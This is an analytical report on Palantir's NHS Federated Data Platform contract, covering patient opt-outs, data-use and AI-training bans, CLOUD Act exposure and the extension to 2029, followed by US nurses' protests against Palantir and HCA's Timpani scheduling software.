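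Patients can also object to the use of their data under Article 21 of the UK General Data Protection Regulation, as a minister confirmed in UK Parliament's *Medical Records*. The 44,000 objections that Stanciuc reported in September rely on this right. However, the controller can refuse an objection if it has compelling grounds to continue, and the right does not apply where the controller is meeting a legal obligation. It may therefore do little for records that trusts must send to NHS England. A patient who objects to a trust's own use of the platform needs to write to the trust, because NHS England doesn't control the trust's instance.

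### Records from GPs

Ministers promised Parliament in 2023 to keep GP records out of the national platform (Campbell, 2026, *WhatsApps show Palantir lobbying to include GP data*). NHS England stated in its assessment that NDIT contained no confidential information collected from GP practices. The separate "Type 1" opt-out, which patients register with their GP to stop their record from leaving the practice for purposes beyond their care, therefore did not apply to NDIT.

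The ministers' promise covered only the national platform, so it did not stop an integrated care board or trust from adding GP records to its own instance. Practices control their records, so a local project would normally need their agreement. medConfidential's *Palantir wins the Federated Data Platform contract (predictably)* warned that GP data might enter a local instance and then move beyond it. The group had repeatedly asked how the two opt-outs would work together but had not received a clear answer.

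Officials seem to have wanted local projects. At the June hearing, the MP Jen Craft cited a report in *The Guardian* that officials had told the previous health secretary that Palantir's reputation would make it harder to encourage areas to include GP data. Ben Coleman, citing the *Financial Times*, said that Matthew Swindells, the chair of four north-west London trusts, had also advocated extending Palantir's work to GP records. Coleman said that, according to one trust's board papers, Swindells had been excluded from decisions about the company. It is unclear how many areas have put GP records on the platform, even as a pilot. The British Medical Association wrote to every board in July to ask.

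Palantir wants the national restriction lifted too. In February 2026 one of its executives used WhatsApp to send Ahmed a briefing note, which Foxglove later obtained. According to Campbell, the note called the logic of joining GP and hospital data "unarguable" and the platform ideal for the job. It acknowledged that the previous government had ruled this out, and advised the minister to "get ahead of and explain" any change before opponents could exploit it. The note does not show that the records have moved, but the 2023 promise was a political commitment that a later government could drop.

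There is a good case for linking the records. A hospital team may need to know what a GP has prescribed, and a board planning diabetes services would learn little from hospital data alone. Greater Manchester already links records without Palantir. Matt Hennessy told MPs that its system combines GP, hospital and social care data and honours opt-outs, and that the area spent a long time building public trust first. Ministers could support linked records and still keep GP data off Palantir's software.

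### Whether Palantir could sell or reuse the data

The contract bans Palantir from selling NHS data and gives it no right to use the data except to provide the service. Under data protection law, the Information Commissioner could fine Palantir, as a processor, if it used records for its own purposes. NHS England could also suspend or end the contract for such a breach, according to a written answer of 5 June from the Department of Health and Social Care (2026). Gill told MPs that "the data is not being sold", and there seems to be no public evidence that it has been.

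Outsiders cannot check all the contract terms that are supposed to protect patient data. The MP Danny Chambers complained in April that the published contract was so heavily redacted that scrutiny was almost impossible. The patients' group use MY data also warned, in *NHS England announce seven-year contract with Palantir worth £330m*, that the redactions could damage public confidence. Redaction is common in commercial contracts and does not imply a hidden right to sell records. NHS England could settle much of the doubt by publishing every clause on data use in full, even if it kept prices and security details confidential.

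The ban also does not stop Palantir from using what it learns about running hospitals to improve its products, which was Laura Gilbert's objection. Tighter rules on patient data would not resolve her objection, because Palantir can learn this without taking patient records.

### Whether it could train AI on the data

The contract explicitly bans Palantir from training models on NHS data. According to NHS England, this ban is part of a wider rule against using the data to develop new Palantir products. A processor that decides to train a model for its own benefit becomes legally responsible as a controller, and would need its own lawful basis for using the records.

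The platform does run AI on patient records. The discharge tool at Chelsea and Westminster, for example, uses a language model to draft letters from patients' notes. The ban applies to training, in which a developer uses records to change the model itself. The trust can instruct a supplier to run a model on patient records without allowing it to train one on them.

The remaining doubt is mostly about whether secret model training would be detected. Someone would need to run the training inside the platform or export a large amount of data. Either should leave traces in the logs, and the NHS keeps copies of those. But Palantir's engineers administer NDIT, and the company's security team shares responsibility for monitoring it. An independent audit of exports and computing use would be better evidence than the contract's wording. The ban also covers only Palantir's own use, so it does not prevent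 the NHS from commissioning a model trained on patient data, though that would need a separate legal justification.

### Whether US authorities could demand it

The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, lets US authorities use a warrant or other legal order to demand data from technology companies under US jurisdiction. The order can cover any data in a company's possession, custody or control, including data stored abroad. An article on longform.social links concern about the Act to the US government's use of health and other databases for immigration enforcement.

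The NHS contract bars Palantir's staff abroad from accessing the data and requires the company to store and process all of it in the United Kingdom. NHS England concludes that the data "remains under UK jurisdiction". This is true, but it does not settle whether US authorities could demand the data, because the CLOUD Act was written to let them demand data stored outside the United States. NHS England's explainer does not mention the Act.

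The NHS's supplier is Palantir Technologies UK, a British company with an American parent. A US court would have to decide whether the parent has enough control over the data to obtain records that its subsidiary handles for the NHS. The ban on overseas access would help Palantir argue that the parent does not. The encryption would help less, because NHS England leaves the keys in systems that Palantir manages. If the NHS held the keys and Palantir could not use them, the company might have nothing readable to hand over, but its software would struggle to analyse the data.

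Palantir could also face contradictory legal duties. UK law allows a data processor such as Palantir to depart from its client's instructions only if UK law requires it to, so an American order to disclose data would not be enough. The company could challenge the order in court, but NHS England has no guarantee that Palantir would win or be allowed to tell it about the order.

There seems to be no public record of a CLOUD Act order for NHS data. American investigators would normally need a legal reason to seek particular information, so a demand for a named suspect's record seems more plausible than one for the records of every hospital patient in England. The risk is probably small for most patients, but storing the data in Britain does not remove it. Replacing Palantir would not be enough either, because Amazon's cloud service holds the platform's data, and Amazon is also an American company.

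## The decision to keep Palantir until 2029

Ministers had to tell Palantir by December 2026 if they wanted its contract to lapse in March 2027. Two committees of MPs urged them during 2026 to let it lapse, but on 16 November ministers extended the contract by two years and promised a new competition for the work.

### From the April debate to two recommendations

Martin Wrigley opened the Westminster Hall debate on 16 April by arguing for better use of NHS data, which he called key to better health results. He wanted the government to correct "a series of mistakes" in its approach, according to Parallel Parliament. Critics said extending the contract "locks in the NHS forever". Neil Shastri-Hurst, the Conservative spokesman, thought the debate showed both the platform's promise and MPs' unease about it.

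The minister, Zubir Ahmed, said the government "will decide later this year", as reported in Pulse's *Government will ‘decide later this year’ whether to end Palantir NHS contract*. He told MPs that the FDP would remain an important part of patient care, but that who held the contract would be "open to question". Ministers kept to that position in November.

The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee went further in its report of 3 June. Pulse reported that the committee wanted the government to commit to using the break clause, then either build a replacement in-house or find one from a British-owned company. Its main concern was national dependence. According to The Next Web's *The UK is reviewing its £330M NHS deal with Palantir*, the committee called the company's growing role in the public sector "an unacceptable point of weakness".

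Palantir's Louis Mosley accused the committee of putting "the politics of the playground before public services". In AJ Bell's *UK urged to end NHS contract with US AI firm Palantir*, he also said that the technology had proved able to deliver more operations. This does not address a complaint about dependence, because hospitals find it harder to give up software that works well.

The Health and Social Care Committee held its hearing on 16 June, with Wrigley as a guest member. Ben Coleman asked several times whether a new supplier could be in place by March 2027 if ministers waited until December to decide. Ayub Bhayat, who runs the FDP for NHS England, could not say. He told MPs that the first competition had taken more than 15 months from the full business case, but that newer procurement law might allow a different process.

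To find out whether leaving was a genuine option, the committee's chair, Layla Moran, asked Preet Kaur Gill, then the minister, if officials had a programme of work on what an exit would involve. Gill said yes. Bhayat then explained that the programme was the contract review itself, so nine months before the first term ended, officials were still working out "how we exit and how can we exit".

On 9 July the committee wrote to Gill, urging her to drop Palantir and asking what advice she had received on finding a new contractor in time. Computer Weekly's *MPs call on NHS to scrap Palantir and its Federated Data Platform* quoted Moran as saying the FDP was "evidently not the only show in town".

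Tom Bartlett, a former NHS England official who led work on the FDP, told Computer Weekly that the recommendation lacked credibility. He complained that the leader of the anti-Palantir campaign (presumably Wrigley) had sat with the committee, and that the first panel of witnesses did not know the platform well. These complaints are partly fair, but three people responsible for the FDP gave evidence on the second panel. Bartlett was also wrong to say that MPs had failed to explore whether an alternative could be ready, since almost all of Coleman's questions were about that. Bartlett thought no alternative would be ready by the break clause, and Bhayat's figure of 15 months supports him.

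### The government review

NHS England's commercial department carried out the review, following Cabinet Office guidance. Digital Health News' *FDP ‘here to stay’ says Patel as Palantir contract faces review* listed the criteria as value for money, delivery and fit with NHS priorities. NHS England said it would also assess which other suppliers were in the market.

Public trust was not on either list, although ministers heard a lot about it. At the June hearing, Gill had said the NHS could not run procurement on "political preference or opinion". James Frith, who later took over her brief, was more willing to discuss the problem. The committee published his letter, *Correspondence from Minister Frith* (2026), on 2 September. In October, the National Data Guardian wrote to the minister on the same subject in *NDG advises minister on public and professional trust in the FDP* (2026).

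Palantir was also lobbying. *Nine reasons why the NHS should ditch Palantir* (Colbert and Chowdhury, 2026) reports that the company hired Tom Watson, a former deputy leader of the Labour Party, in September. Novara Media reported in October that Palantir had sent letters, which Novara called intimidating, to MPs who criticised the company in Parliament.

The *Financial Times* reported in early November that the review had concluded it was "not practical to replace Palantir's software within the next four months", citing unnamed people familiar with the matter. The review does not seem to be public, although NHS England had promised to be clear about the evidence it used.

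Digital Health News' *Pressure mounts from MPs on Palantir’s role in the NHS* included a suggestion that ministers might also have had a legal problem. NHS England had spent years advertising the platform's benefits, so Palantir might have challenged a termination. That risk would be serious if the NHS cancelled a contract midway and blamed poor performance, but it looks smaller for a contract that reaches the end of its committed term, which is how Gill and Coleman both described this one.

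### What Frith announced

Frith told MPs that the contract would run until March 2029 and called the extension "a bridge, not the destination", as Stan reported. A formal tender will start in the second half of 2027, and the government expects it to take 18 months. The tender will put more weight on open standards and on systems that work together. Frith wants more room for British technology, but foreign companies may bid. He did not say whether Palantir would be one of them.

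A tender that starts on 1 July 2027 and takes 18 months will finish at the beginning of January 2029, three months before the contract ends. If it starts after September, it will finish after the contract has ended. Unless the 18 months include moving hospitals to the new system, there will be hardly any time for the move.

Ministers have ways around this. Good Law Project says the transition process begins in January 2027, so officials could do much of the preparation before the tender opens. The contract also lets ministers extend it twice more, by a year each time. A late tender could easily lead to a request for another year, which would keep Palantir in the NHS past March 2029, the date several headlines gave for its departure.

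Imperial College London's final evaluation of the platform, due in April 2029, will come too late to guide the choice of supplier.

The government does not appear to have published a price for the two extra years. A rough estimate is £74 million to £94 million, though actual spending depends on use. The higher figure comes from spreading the £330 million ceiling evenly over seven years. The lower figure comes from subtracting the £182.2 million in the official notice from that ceiling and spreading the remainder evenly over the last four years.

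### What the NHS could take to another supplier

Gill told the Health and Social Care Committee, "We are not locked into Palantir," and pointed out that the Homes for Ukraine scheme had already moved away from Palantir. Campaigners think the extension proves the opposite. However, some parts of the platform would be much easier to move than others.

| Part | What the NHS could take | What it would have to replace or rebuild |
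|---|---|---|
| Data | All of it | Connections to each hospital's systems |
| Data model | The NHS's own definitions | Anything that mixes those definitions with Palantir's format |
| Workflows | The rules and code that NHS staff wrote | The Foundry tools that run them |
| Applications | Designs and code that NHS England owns | Parts that work only on Foundry |
| Staff skills | Knowledge of NHS data and of common programming languages | Experience of the new system |

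The data is the easiest part of leaving Palantir. NHS England says users can export it at any time, and hospitals' patient record systems would carry on as before. The Department of Health and Social Care said in a written answer that NHS organisations would keep control of their data if the contract ended.

The data model should move too, if it is as free of restrictions as NHS England believes. Nigel Shadbolt's advice to get a warranty from Palantir is worth following before the tender opens, because bidders need to know whether they can use the model freely.

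Workflows are harder to move. Suppose a patient cancels and the theatres module offers the free session to somebody else. The NHS may own the rule that picks the next patient, and a new supplier could read it. But the software also has to check that the scheduler may see that patient's record and send the booking back to the hospital's own system. If Foundry's tools do those jobs, the new supplier needs its own tools, and somebody has to test them with real schedulers before a hospital can rely on them. (The example is simplified, and the work would vary from one application to another.)

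Palantir has also learned which questions hospitals ask of their data and how hospital staff work. Shadbolt told MPs that the NHS should find a way to capture this knowledge, since taxpayers had paid for it. The government could do that now by having NHS staff document each workflow and publishing the results for all bidders. The documentation would be useful even if Palantir won the contract again.

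Some people in the NHS think a move would be fairly simple. Will Monaghan, who leads digital services for hospitals in Leicester and Northamptonshire, reportedly told a conference in March that the NHS could "lift and shift" to another platform. The quotation comes from a reader's comment below Digital Health News' *Government considers use of break clause in Palantir NHS contract*, so it is weak evidence. The claim is also more plausible for the data than for the applications.

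Contract terms cannot do much about staff skills. NHS England says its own staff develop and maintain many of the national products, which should make it less dependent on Palantir. But integrated care boards are cutting their staff by half, and NHS England is shrinking too. Bhayat accepted there would be fewer digital staff. Matt Hennessy of NHS Greater Manchester said boards had already lost essential staff through voluntary redundancy, and that failing to develop the workforce left the NHS too reliant on suppliers' skills.

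Pay may make this worse. The MP Danny Beales put an NHS data engineer's salary at about £49,000, compared with £70,000 to £100,000 in some private jobs. Bhayat replied that £49,000 was the entry level and that engineers in his team earned up to £90,000. If the NHS loses these engineers before 2029, it will struggle to maintain or move the code it owns.

Hennessy agreed with Moran that lock-in was most dangerous for organisations that had very little before the FDP and built everything on it. He thought these organisations were also benefiting most, because any digital system is better than spreadsheets and paper. A large hospital with good systems of its own could lose the FDP without much trouble, but a poorer one might have nothing to go back to. Leaving will therefore probably become harder as the platform reaches the trusts that need it most.

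NHS England's planning guidance says trusts are expected to move towards the platform by 2028–29, the year in which Palantir's contract is due to end. Gill said in June that she would be happy to look at that guidance again. If ministers don't change it, some trusts may install Foundry tools and train staff on them just before having to switch.

### Would leaving have disrupted care?

The government's first argument is that an exit could disrupt services that use the platform every day. Gill listed waiting lists, discharges, vaccination programmes and operating theatres. Sarah Scobie of the Nuffield Trust told MPs that NHS England's national instance of the platform would also need replacing.

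Rob Thompson, the NHS's chief digital officer, said that procuring a replacement and moving to it can take between one and three years. He also objected that the NHS would have to stop developing the old platform while the new one caught up. His summary, "the benefits will stop as we exit", overstates the loss, because a discharge tool that works today can keep working during a handover. Hospitals would go without new tools and improvements for a year or more.

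So ministers were right that nobody could replace Palantir in four months. Even a decision in June would probably have come too late for March 2027, given how long the first competition took. Hennessy did tell MPs there was still time, but only if the NHS reconsidered what it was buying and focused on common standards, with local organisations developing more of their own tools.

Foxglove says the four-month limit was irrelevant because the contract requires Palantir to provide "bridging support for up to 24 months" if it ends. Tom Hegarty, Foxglove's head of communications, told Novara Media that the reported reason for the extension was "frankly, nonsense".

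The contract's exit terms are in Schedule 8.5, according to a minister's answer from the Department of Health and Social Care. Another answer, published by UK Parliament, confirms that they would take effect if the contract ended. The 24-month figure is Foxglove's reading of the contract. It matters whether Palantir would have to run the full service throughout or only help with the move, what it could charge, and whether the support applies when the contract expires as well as when the NHS terminates it.

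If Foxglove is right on all of that, letting the contract end in March 2027 would have kept Palantir's support in place until March 2029, the same month the extension runs out. The NHS could have opened a tender in January 2027 and, at the pace of the first one, chosen a supplier by about April 2028. Hospitals would then have had nearly a year to move, compared with three months at best under the government's timetable.

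That comparison favours Foxglove's plan a little, because officials would have needed to write a specification first, and the last one took years. Palantir would also have had less reason to do good work for a customer that was leaving. The extension keeps the service running normally and lets development continue, which is an advantage for a trust that has just started using the platform.

The risk of disruption explains why the NHS needed Palantir beyond March 2027, but not why ministers chose an extension over a managed exit or why the tender must wait until the second half of 2027. To justify those choices, ministers would have to show what Schedule 8.5 fails to cover, most obviously by publishing the review.

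Thompson also told MPs that officials could only work out the risks of moving once they had ended the contract, run a tender and picked a winner. This is true of any big change of supplier and will still be true in 2029, so if ministers want certainty before they commit to leaving, they will never leave. Moran concluded that the choice was partly one of principle, about whether public trust and British control were worth a slower programme. Jon Hoeksma, a health technology analyst and former editor of Digital Health, told Colbert and Chowdhury that getting the FDP away from Palantir would take "a significant amount of work, beginning now".

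### Greater Manchester as an alternative

Opponents often point to Greater Manchester to show that the NHS can manage without Palantir. Its integrated care board built its own system from separate components, so it can replace one part without rebuilding the rest. The system also includes GP and social care records, which make it more useful than the FDP for planning neighbourhood care.

Hennessy named Leeds, Dorset, Kent, London and the Thames Valley as other areas with similar systems. Graphnet, a supplier of shared care records, linked several of its customers through a programme called Cypher, so they could copy each other's dashboards. Wrigley claimed that systems like these already cover at least 30 per cent of the population. Hennessy would not confirm the percentage, but he agreed that there was "definitely an existing infrastructure".

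This is good evidence that integrated care boards have alternatives, but much weaker evidence that hospitals do, because Hennessy's team did not build its system to run wards or operating theatres. Bhayat told MPs that every NHS trust in Greater Manchester uses one FDP tool to manage a single queue for diagnostic tests and another to follow up patients after treatment.

Hennessy said electronic patient records can already do some of the FDP's jobs, so some hospitals could get part of what they need from their own records systems. Thompson countered that most hospitals have nothing as good as the FDP, but he relied on the number of hospitals that had signed up. Neither man had a survey comparing what hospitals' own systems can do. The government needs one before it writes the new tender, or it may buy features that many hospitals already have.

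Copying Greater Manchester would also be slow, because it has worked as a single area for much longer than many boards, some of which formed recently. Its technology is not entirely British either. Shadbolt called it "proof of what you can do", but said that replacing Palantir with a fully British system would be a stretch.

Under a more realistic plan, the NHS would keep its data model as the common standard, let boards such as Greater Manchester run their own systems, and buy hospital tools separately from several companies. That would fit Frith's talk of open standards. The NHS would also need more skilled people to make the systems and tools work together, but it is losing them.

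### Reactions to the extension

Good Law Project headlined its response "WIN". Duncan McCann, who leads its work on data, called the decision "an incredible government climbdown" and wanted ministers to help NHS organisations start removing Palantir's applications at once. The group also criticised Frith for repeating a benefits figure that it said the statistics regulator had called misleading.

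Foxglove's Hegarty (2026) wrote in *Government announces FDP contract to end in 2029* that the new tender could be a big step forward, but that the extension looked "disturbingly like" the lock-in the group had warned about. He vowed to oppose any further extension. Before the announcement, Amnesty's Tom Guha had told Novara Media that two more years would let Palantir "bed in further".

Palantir called the decision "good news for patients and for the NHS" and said it would invest more in the United Kingdom over the two years. According to Hegarty, Palantir's chief lobbyist emailed MPs on the morning of the statement to say the extension was a "certainty", and explained how the company would use the time to improve its position for future contracts.

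Good Law Project and Palantir were celebrating different parts of the decision. Good Law Project welcomed the end date and the new competition, neither of which the government had promised in the spring, while Palantir welcomed two more years of work in which to prepare for that competition.

Later comment has mostly been about what Frith left out. On 21 November, the blogger EuropeanPowell (2026) noted in *One end date is not an exit* that Frith had said nothing about Palantir's other government contracts, and that it was still unclear whether the company would be allowed to bid for the new contract. After the statement, EveryDoctor wrote that many people had hoped the government would let the current contract end in 2027.

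In June, Thompson gave the nearest thing to an official answer on Palantir's right to bid, when MPs asked about a different project, the planned single patient record. He said there was "nothing to stop them bidding for any Government work". Gill added that a proven breach of British or international law should count in any contract decision, but that allegations could not. Unless ministers change the rules or find such a breach, Palantir can presumably bid for the next contract, with five years' experience of running the platform.

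## The San Francisco nurses' march of 30 September 2026

Unlike British campaigners, American nurses have no single contract to oppose. The nurses who marched through San Francisco the day before the British protests called on all their hospitals to cut ties with Palantir immediately. The march ended outside a federal immigration building.

The California Nurses Association (CNA), National Nurses United's state affiliate, was holding its annual convention at the Marriott Marquis hotel that week. Marchers left the hotel at about 2 p.m. and walked with a police escort along Market and Sansome Streets to ICE's offices at 630 Sansome Street. A truck with the sign "Palantir tracks, ICE attacks!" led the march. Most marchers wore the union's color, red, and some carried red umbrellas with eyes on them to show that nurses were watching Palantir.

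Gazetteer SF put the crowd at "hundreds" of nurses, administrators and union organisers. Michelle Gutierrez Vo, the CNA's president, estimated 1,500, which she said was nearly everyone at the convention. Nobody seems to have counted the crowd, and her figure may be the convention's total attendance, in which case it is probably a little high. The marchers were also some of the union's keenest members and were already in town for the week, so the turnout is weak evidence of what other Californian nurses think.

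### What the nurses said

The newspaper reported only one complaint about something the software had supposedly already done. Jennifer Lloyd said it had wrongly filled infection rooms, and gave this as an example of "so many errors" in hospitals that use Palantir.

If this happens often, it is a serious fault, because an infectious patient then has to wait elsewhere or share a ward. But Lloyd works for Adventist Health Primary Care in San Luis Obispo. Primary care clinics do not normally assign hospital beds, and Adventist Health is not among Palantir's known customers. She may have seen the problem in an earlier job or heard about it from hospital colleagues.

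A hospital could check her claim fairly easily. For each stay in an isolation room, it could look up whether a clinician had asked for isolation, then compare the share of unnecessary stays before and after it installed the software. It would need the earlier figure because staff using a whiteboard also put patients in the wrong rooms.

Natasha Kaur, who said she worked for Kaiser Permanente, a large Californian hospital system, worried along with her colleagues that AI would start taking nurses off shifts to save money. California law requires a minimum number of nurses for a given number of patients, but a scheduling program could meet that minimum and still send home an extra nurse needed on a ward of unusually sick patients.

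Lloyd and several others also feared that Palantir would collect patients' citizenship status and share it with immigration agencies. "It's breaking confidentiality laws," Lloyd said. American privacy law generally allows a hospital to share records with a contractor that handles them on its behalf, so using Palantir is not in itself a breach. The nurses have some reason to worry, since federal officials did give immigration agencies records from Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. But those records came from the government, and none of the nurses quoted gave an example of a hospital's Palantir system sending records to ICE.

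Many of the nurses who spoke to the newspaper did not know whether their own hospital used Palantir, but they expected most hospitals to use it soon.

### Which Californian hospitals use Palantir

The best public list of Palantir's hospital customers is the June 2026 factsheet by Popular Democracy and American Friends Service Committee, who warn that it is incomplete. Its clearest Californian case is HCA Healthcare, whose *Far West Division Community Impact Report* (2025) covers seven hospitals in California and Nevada. CMQCC (2026), a maternity-care organisation, names HCA as the owner of Good Samaritan in San Jose and also lists Riverside Community Hospital under HCA. The Federation of American Hospitals lists Los Robles in Thousand Oaks as another HCA hospital.

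That makes at least three HCA hospitals in California. HCA uses Palantir's Timpani scheduling software at only some of its hospitals, and there seems to be no public list of them, so it is unclear whether any of these three uses it.

| Organisation | On the campaigners' list? | Position in California |
|---|---|---|
| HCA Healthcare | Yes | Owns at least three hospitals; unclear which use Palantir |
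| Option Care Health | Yes | Gives drugs by drip at patients' homes and other sites in every state; chose Palantir for nurse scheduling |
| Kaiser Permanente | No | No known Palantir contract |
| Adventist Health | No | No known Palantir contract |
| San Mateo Health System | No | NNU wrote in February that it "may" use Palantir |

Kaiser is therefore not a documented Palantir customer. It could have an undisclosed contract, but nothing in its nurses' long dispute with it over AI points to one. Neither of the two nurses Gazetteer SF named works for a company known to use Palantir.

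Nurses' uncertainty is understandable, because Palantir can reach a hospital through other organisations. Pennic (2025) reported in *Palantir + TeleTracking Partner to Power Smarter Hospital Operations* that TeleTracking, which sells software for running hospitals, would combine its main platform with Foundry and Palantir's AI tools. A nurse could use the combined product every day and see only TeleTracking's name. The Joint Commission, which accredits more than 80 per cent of American hospitals, also announced a partnership with Palantir in May 2025 to change how it gathers and uses safety data. Neither arrangement is evidence that Palantir's software places patients or schedules nurses at a particular hospital.

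### The union's campaign before the march

NNU had already raised immigration enforcement and staffing together in February 2026, when it organized the Palo Alto vigil for people killed by immigration agents. Among them was Alex Pretti, a nurse who died while observing agents in Minneapolis. In its notice for the vigil, NNU also complained about HCA's scheduling software.

In March, National Nurses United and a local campaign group announced that Ro Khanna, a California congressman, had given up all the contributions he had received from Palantir. CNA nurses then planned a press conference at the district office of Sara Jacobs, another California representative, to ask her to "reject any cooperation with Palantir".

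The nurses next targeted an employer, HCA. National Nurses United's *Union nurses to protest Palantir and HCA collaboration at Frist Gala* (2026) announced a protest in Nashville on 18 April, outside a black-tie event at the museum named after the family behind HCA. Nurses planned to give guests leaflets about HCA's dealings with Palantir. The union, which represents more than 10,000 nurses at 19 HCA hospitals, said HCA had refused to tell nurses how it protected their data and their patients' data.

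The Nashville notice attributes the claim that Palantir manages 21 per cent of American hospital beds to a Palantir executive in August 2024. By August 2026, National Nurses United was stating the figure as a current fact in *NNU nurses to participate in nationwide protests against Palantir*, without mentioning the executive or the date.

Nurses in Maine got a more specific answer from their employer. Bangor Daily News' *Nurses demand Maine Health cancel contract with Palantir* (2026) reported that nurses at Maine Medical Center were frustrated by how little they knew about the Palantir contract. According to National Nurses United's *MaineHealth management refuses to cut ties with Palantir*, managers rejected the nurses' demands in a letter of 13 July. On 22 July, the day before a union rally, MaineHealth (2026) said it used a Palantir product in appeals on behalf of patients whose insurers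 had refused to pay. Removing the product would do nothing for staffing and might slow those appeals until the hospital found a replacement, but it would satisfy nurses who object to paying an ICE supplier.

The protests of 27 August were the union's largest co-ordinated action against Palantir. In each of the eight cities, nurses placed 50 pairs of baby shoes in the street, one pair for every ten babies held in immigration detention since President Trump returned to office. Cathy Kennedy, a president of the union, told Kolhatkar in *Why Are Nurses Protesting AI Surveillance Company Palantir* that two busloads of nurses had travelled from Sacramento to Palo Alto.

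Chicago's nurses were protesting partly over how their pensions were invested. *Nurses protest nationwide against Palantir, citing ICE surveillance and hospital automation* (Harrison, 2026) reported that they rallied outside the Cook County Pension Board, which has millions of dollars of nurses' pension money in Palantir. They blocked the street for about 15 minutes.

### The dispute at Kaiser

Five days later, on 1 September, the union picketed Kaiser over AI and staffing. Local News Matters listed 22 sites for the pickets, and KALW's *Kaiser nurses picket over staffing and AI* (2026) confirmed that they went ahead. The CNA was in the early stages of negotiating a new contract for more than 25,000 Kaiser nurses. It wanted safe staffing on every unit and shift, and a role for nurses in deciding how Kaiser tests and introduces AI.

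Amy Scott-Slovick, a nurse at Kaiser's Walnut Creek hospital for 29 years, gave an example unrelated to scheduling software. Kaiser now uses cameras to watch patients who are confused or likely to fall. It used to pay somebody to sit with them. If a patient tries to get up, the remote monitor alerts the ward, and a nurse may have to leave another patient to respond. Scott-Slovick thinks Kaiser does this to save money.

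Kaiser said it meets and often exceeds the state's staffing minimums, and adjusts staffing each shift using a patient classification system it developed with CNA nurses. It also said that technology supports nurses' judgement, and that its existing contract with the union contains that principle. This is a fair answer to a claim that nurses have no say, but it does not settle whether they should have a say before Kaiser introduces a new tool, or whether the camera is as safe as the sitter.

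The dispute predates the campaign against Palantir. In 2024 CNA members rallied at Kaiser's San Francisco hospital against software from Epic that, according to Local News Matters, predicted patients' care needs and when to discharge them. In March 2026 Kaiser nurses joined mental health workers in a one-day strike over AI, according to KFF Health News' *Thousands Of Kaiser Nurses Join Strike Over Use Of AI*. Kaiser accused the unions of misrepresenting its plans.

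The Markup's *Kaiser Permanente nurses say technology is making their jobs and patient care* (2026) reported that call-centre nurses also complained that AI systems had rated their empathy and tone of voice. The CNA represents about 1,000 of these nurses. California's legislature was also considering a bill to protect doctors and nurses from retaliation if they overrode an automated recommendation about care, whichever company had made the software.

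### Joining a workplace demand to a political one

The union wants hospitals to stop using Palantir because of its software's effect on nursing and the company's work for ICE. Nurses cannot cancel ICE's contracts, but they can embarrass a hospital that pays the same supplier. Immigration enforcement also affects their work, since they cannot treat patients who are too frightened to come in. Kennedy's reason was that "everyone trusts a nurse." Working with immigrant and peace groups brings the nurses research and larger crowds. The American Friends Service Committee, which helped write the list of Palantir's hospital customers, joined the nurses on 27 August.

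The main argument against joining the two demands is that they need different remedies. A hospital could replace Palantir with another company's scheduling program and cut just as many shifts. It could also give nurses full control of their rotas and keep paying Palantir. Kaiser's nurses have most of the same workplace complaints, though Kaiser has no known Palantir contract, so getting rid of the company would not be enough to resolve them.

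A joint campaign may also be weaker at the bargaining table. American employers have to bargain with a union over working conditions, but probably not over what a supplier does for the government. And a broad campaign is easier for an employer to dismiss. When nurses picketed Kaiser's Los Angeles hospital in September 2025, the company called the protest part of a national campaign and "an opportunity to gain visibility", according to ABC7's *Kaiser Permanente nurses hit picket line to protest recent layoffs and AI*. Some nurses presumably support immigration enforcement, or disagree with the union's allies about Gaza, but still want a say in staffing.

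The union's argument about public money is weaker than its other arguments. National Nurses United contrasted Palantir's federal contracts with more than $1 trillion in cuts to public health insurance. By the union's own figures, Palantir received $2.5 billion from 2009 to 2025 and later made agreements worth $11 billion. Recovering the full amount, about $13.5 billion, would replace little more than 1 per cent of the cuts. The union's comparison with the whole cost of immigration detention involves much more money, but most of it does not go to Palantir.

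On balance, combining the political and workplace demands makes most sense at HCA, where nurses object to both Palantir's work for ICE and its scheduling software. In Maine the case against the contract is mostly political, while at Kaiser it is almost entirely about the workplace. The union seems to recognise this, because the demands reported from the Kaiser pickets did not mention Palantir. Many of the marchers could not have said which Palantir products their hospitals use. A demand that would suit every hospital is to disclose those products, what data they hold and whether a nurse can overrule them.

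### Replies and results

Gazetteer SF's report of the march quotes no reply from Palantir or any hospital. The American Hospital Association's *How Hospital Command Centers Streamline Patient Flow* (2026), published three months before the march, makes the industry's general case for bed-management software. It reports that three hospitals run by Sutter Health, a Californian system, moved patients through their emergency departments 8 per cent faster in 2025 and cut excess days in hospital by 27 per cent, which the association equates to 12 extra beds a day.

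These figures concern command centres in general, and Sutter is not on the campaigners' list of Palantir customers. They are also the hospitals' own figures for improvement over time, so they have the same weakness as NHS England's before-and-after counts. They measure speed, and a hospital could get faster and still put the wrong patients in its infection rooms. For example, AdventHealth, a different company from Lloyd's employer, told the association that its command centre had cut the wait between emergency admission and a bed by more than 23 minutes.

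Since the march, no California hospital seems to have announced that it is dropping Palantir. A private hospital could sign or end a contract without telling anyone. The campaign's clearest result in California is still Khanna's decision about his donations, which he made six months before the march.

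## Palantir's nurse-staffing software at HCA Healthcare

HCA Healthcare pays Palantir, an ICE supplier, for software that helps decide which nurses work each shift, so both of the nurses' complaints about Palantir apply there. HCA developed the software, called Timpani, with Palantir and launched it at nine hospitals in 2023, then planned to add another 80. By November 2026, more than 130 of HCA's roughly 186 hospitals were using it, according to El Financiero's *IA ‘esclaviza’ a enfermeras en Estados Unidos* (2026), a Bloomberg story in Spanish.

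HCA presents Timpani as a way to save managers time and give nurses the shifts they want, but many of its nurses think it is a way to cut staff. WGCU's *Nurses from HCA facilities to protest use of Palantir app* (2026) reported that HCA nurses planned to protest in Tampa on 2 December.

### How Timpani builds a schedule

Before Timpani, a nurse manager typically spent 10 to 20 hours a month fitting names to shifts. HCA's descriptions of the new process, taken together, give roughly these steps:

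1. The software forecasts how many patients a unit will have. HCA's data scientists have also built models that predict waves of flu, Covid-19 and childhood illnesses, and how much work the patients are likely to need.
2. It converts the forecast into a number of nurses. For this, somebody has to decide how many patients one nurse can look after. HCA does not seem to publish the numbers it uses.
3. It proposes a schedule. According to HCA Healthcare's *Innovative Nurse Scheduling Solutions Transforming Patient Care* (2025), the program runs millions of scenarios, using staff preferences, skills and scheduling rules, and picks the best one for the unit.
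4. A manager reviews the schedule and posts it.
5. On the day, staff call in sick and patients arrive unexpectedly. HCA's chief analytics officer said in Becker’s Hospital Review's *The ‘immediate value’ of AI at HCA* that Timpani also supports staffing decisions after managers post the schedule. Nurses can use a phone app to pick up extra shifts.

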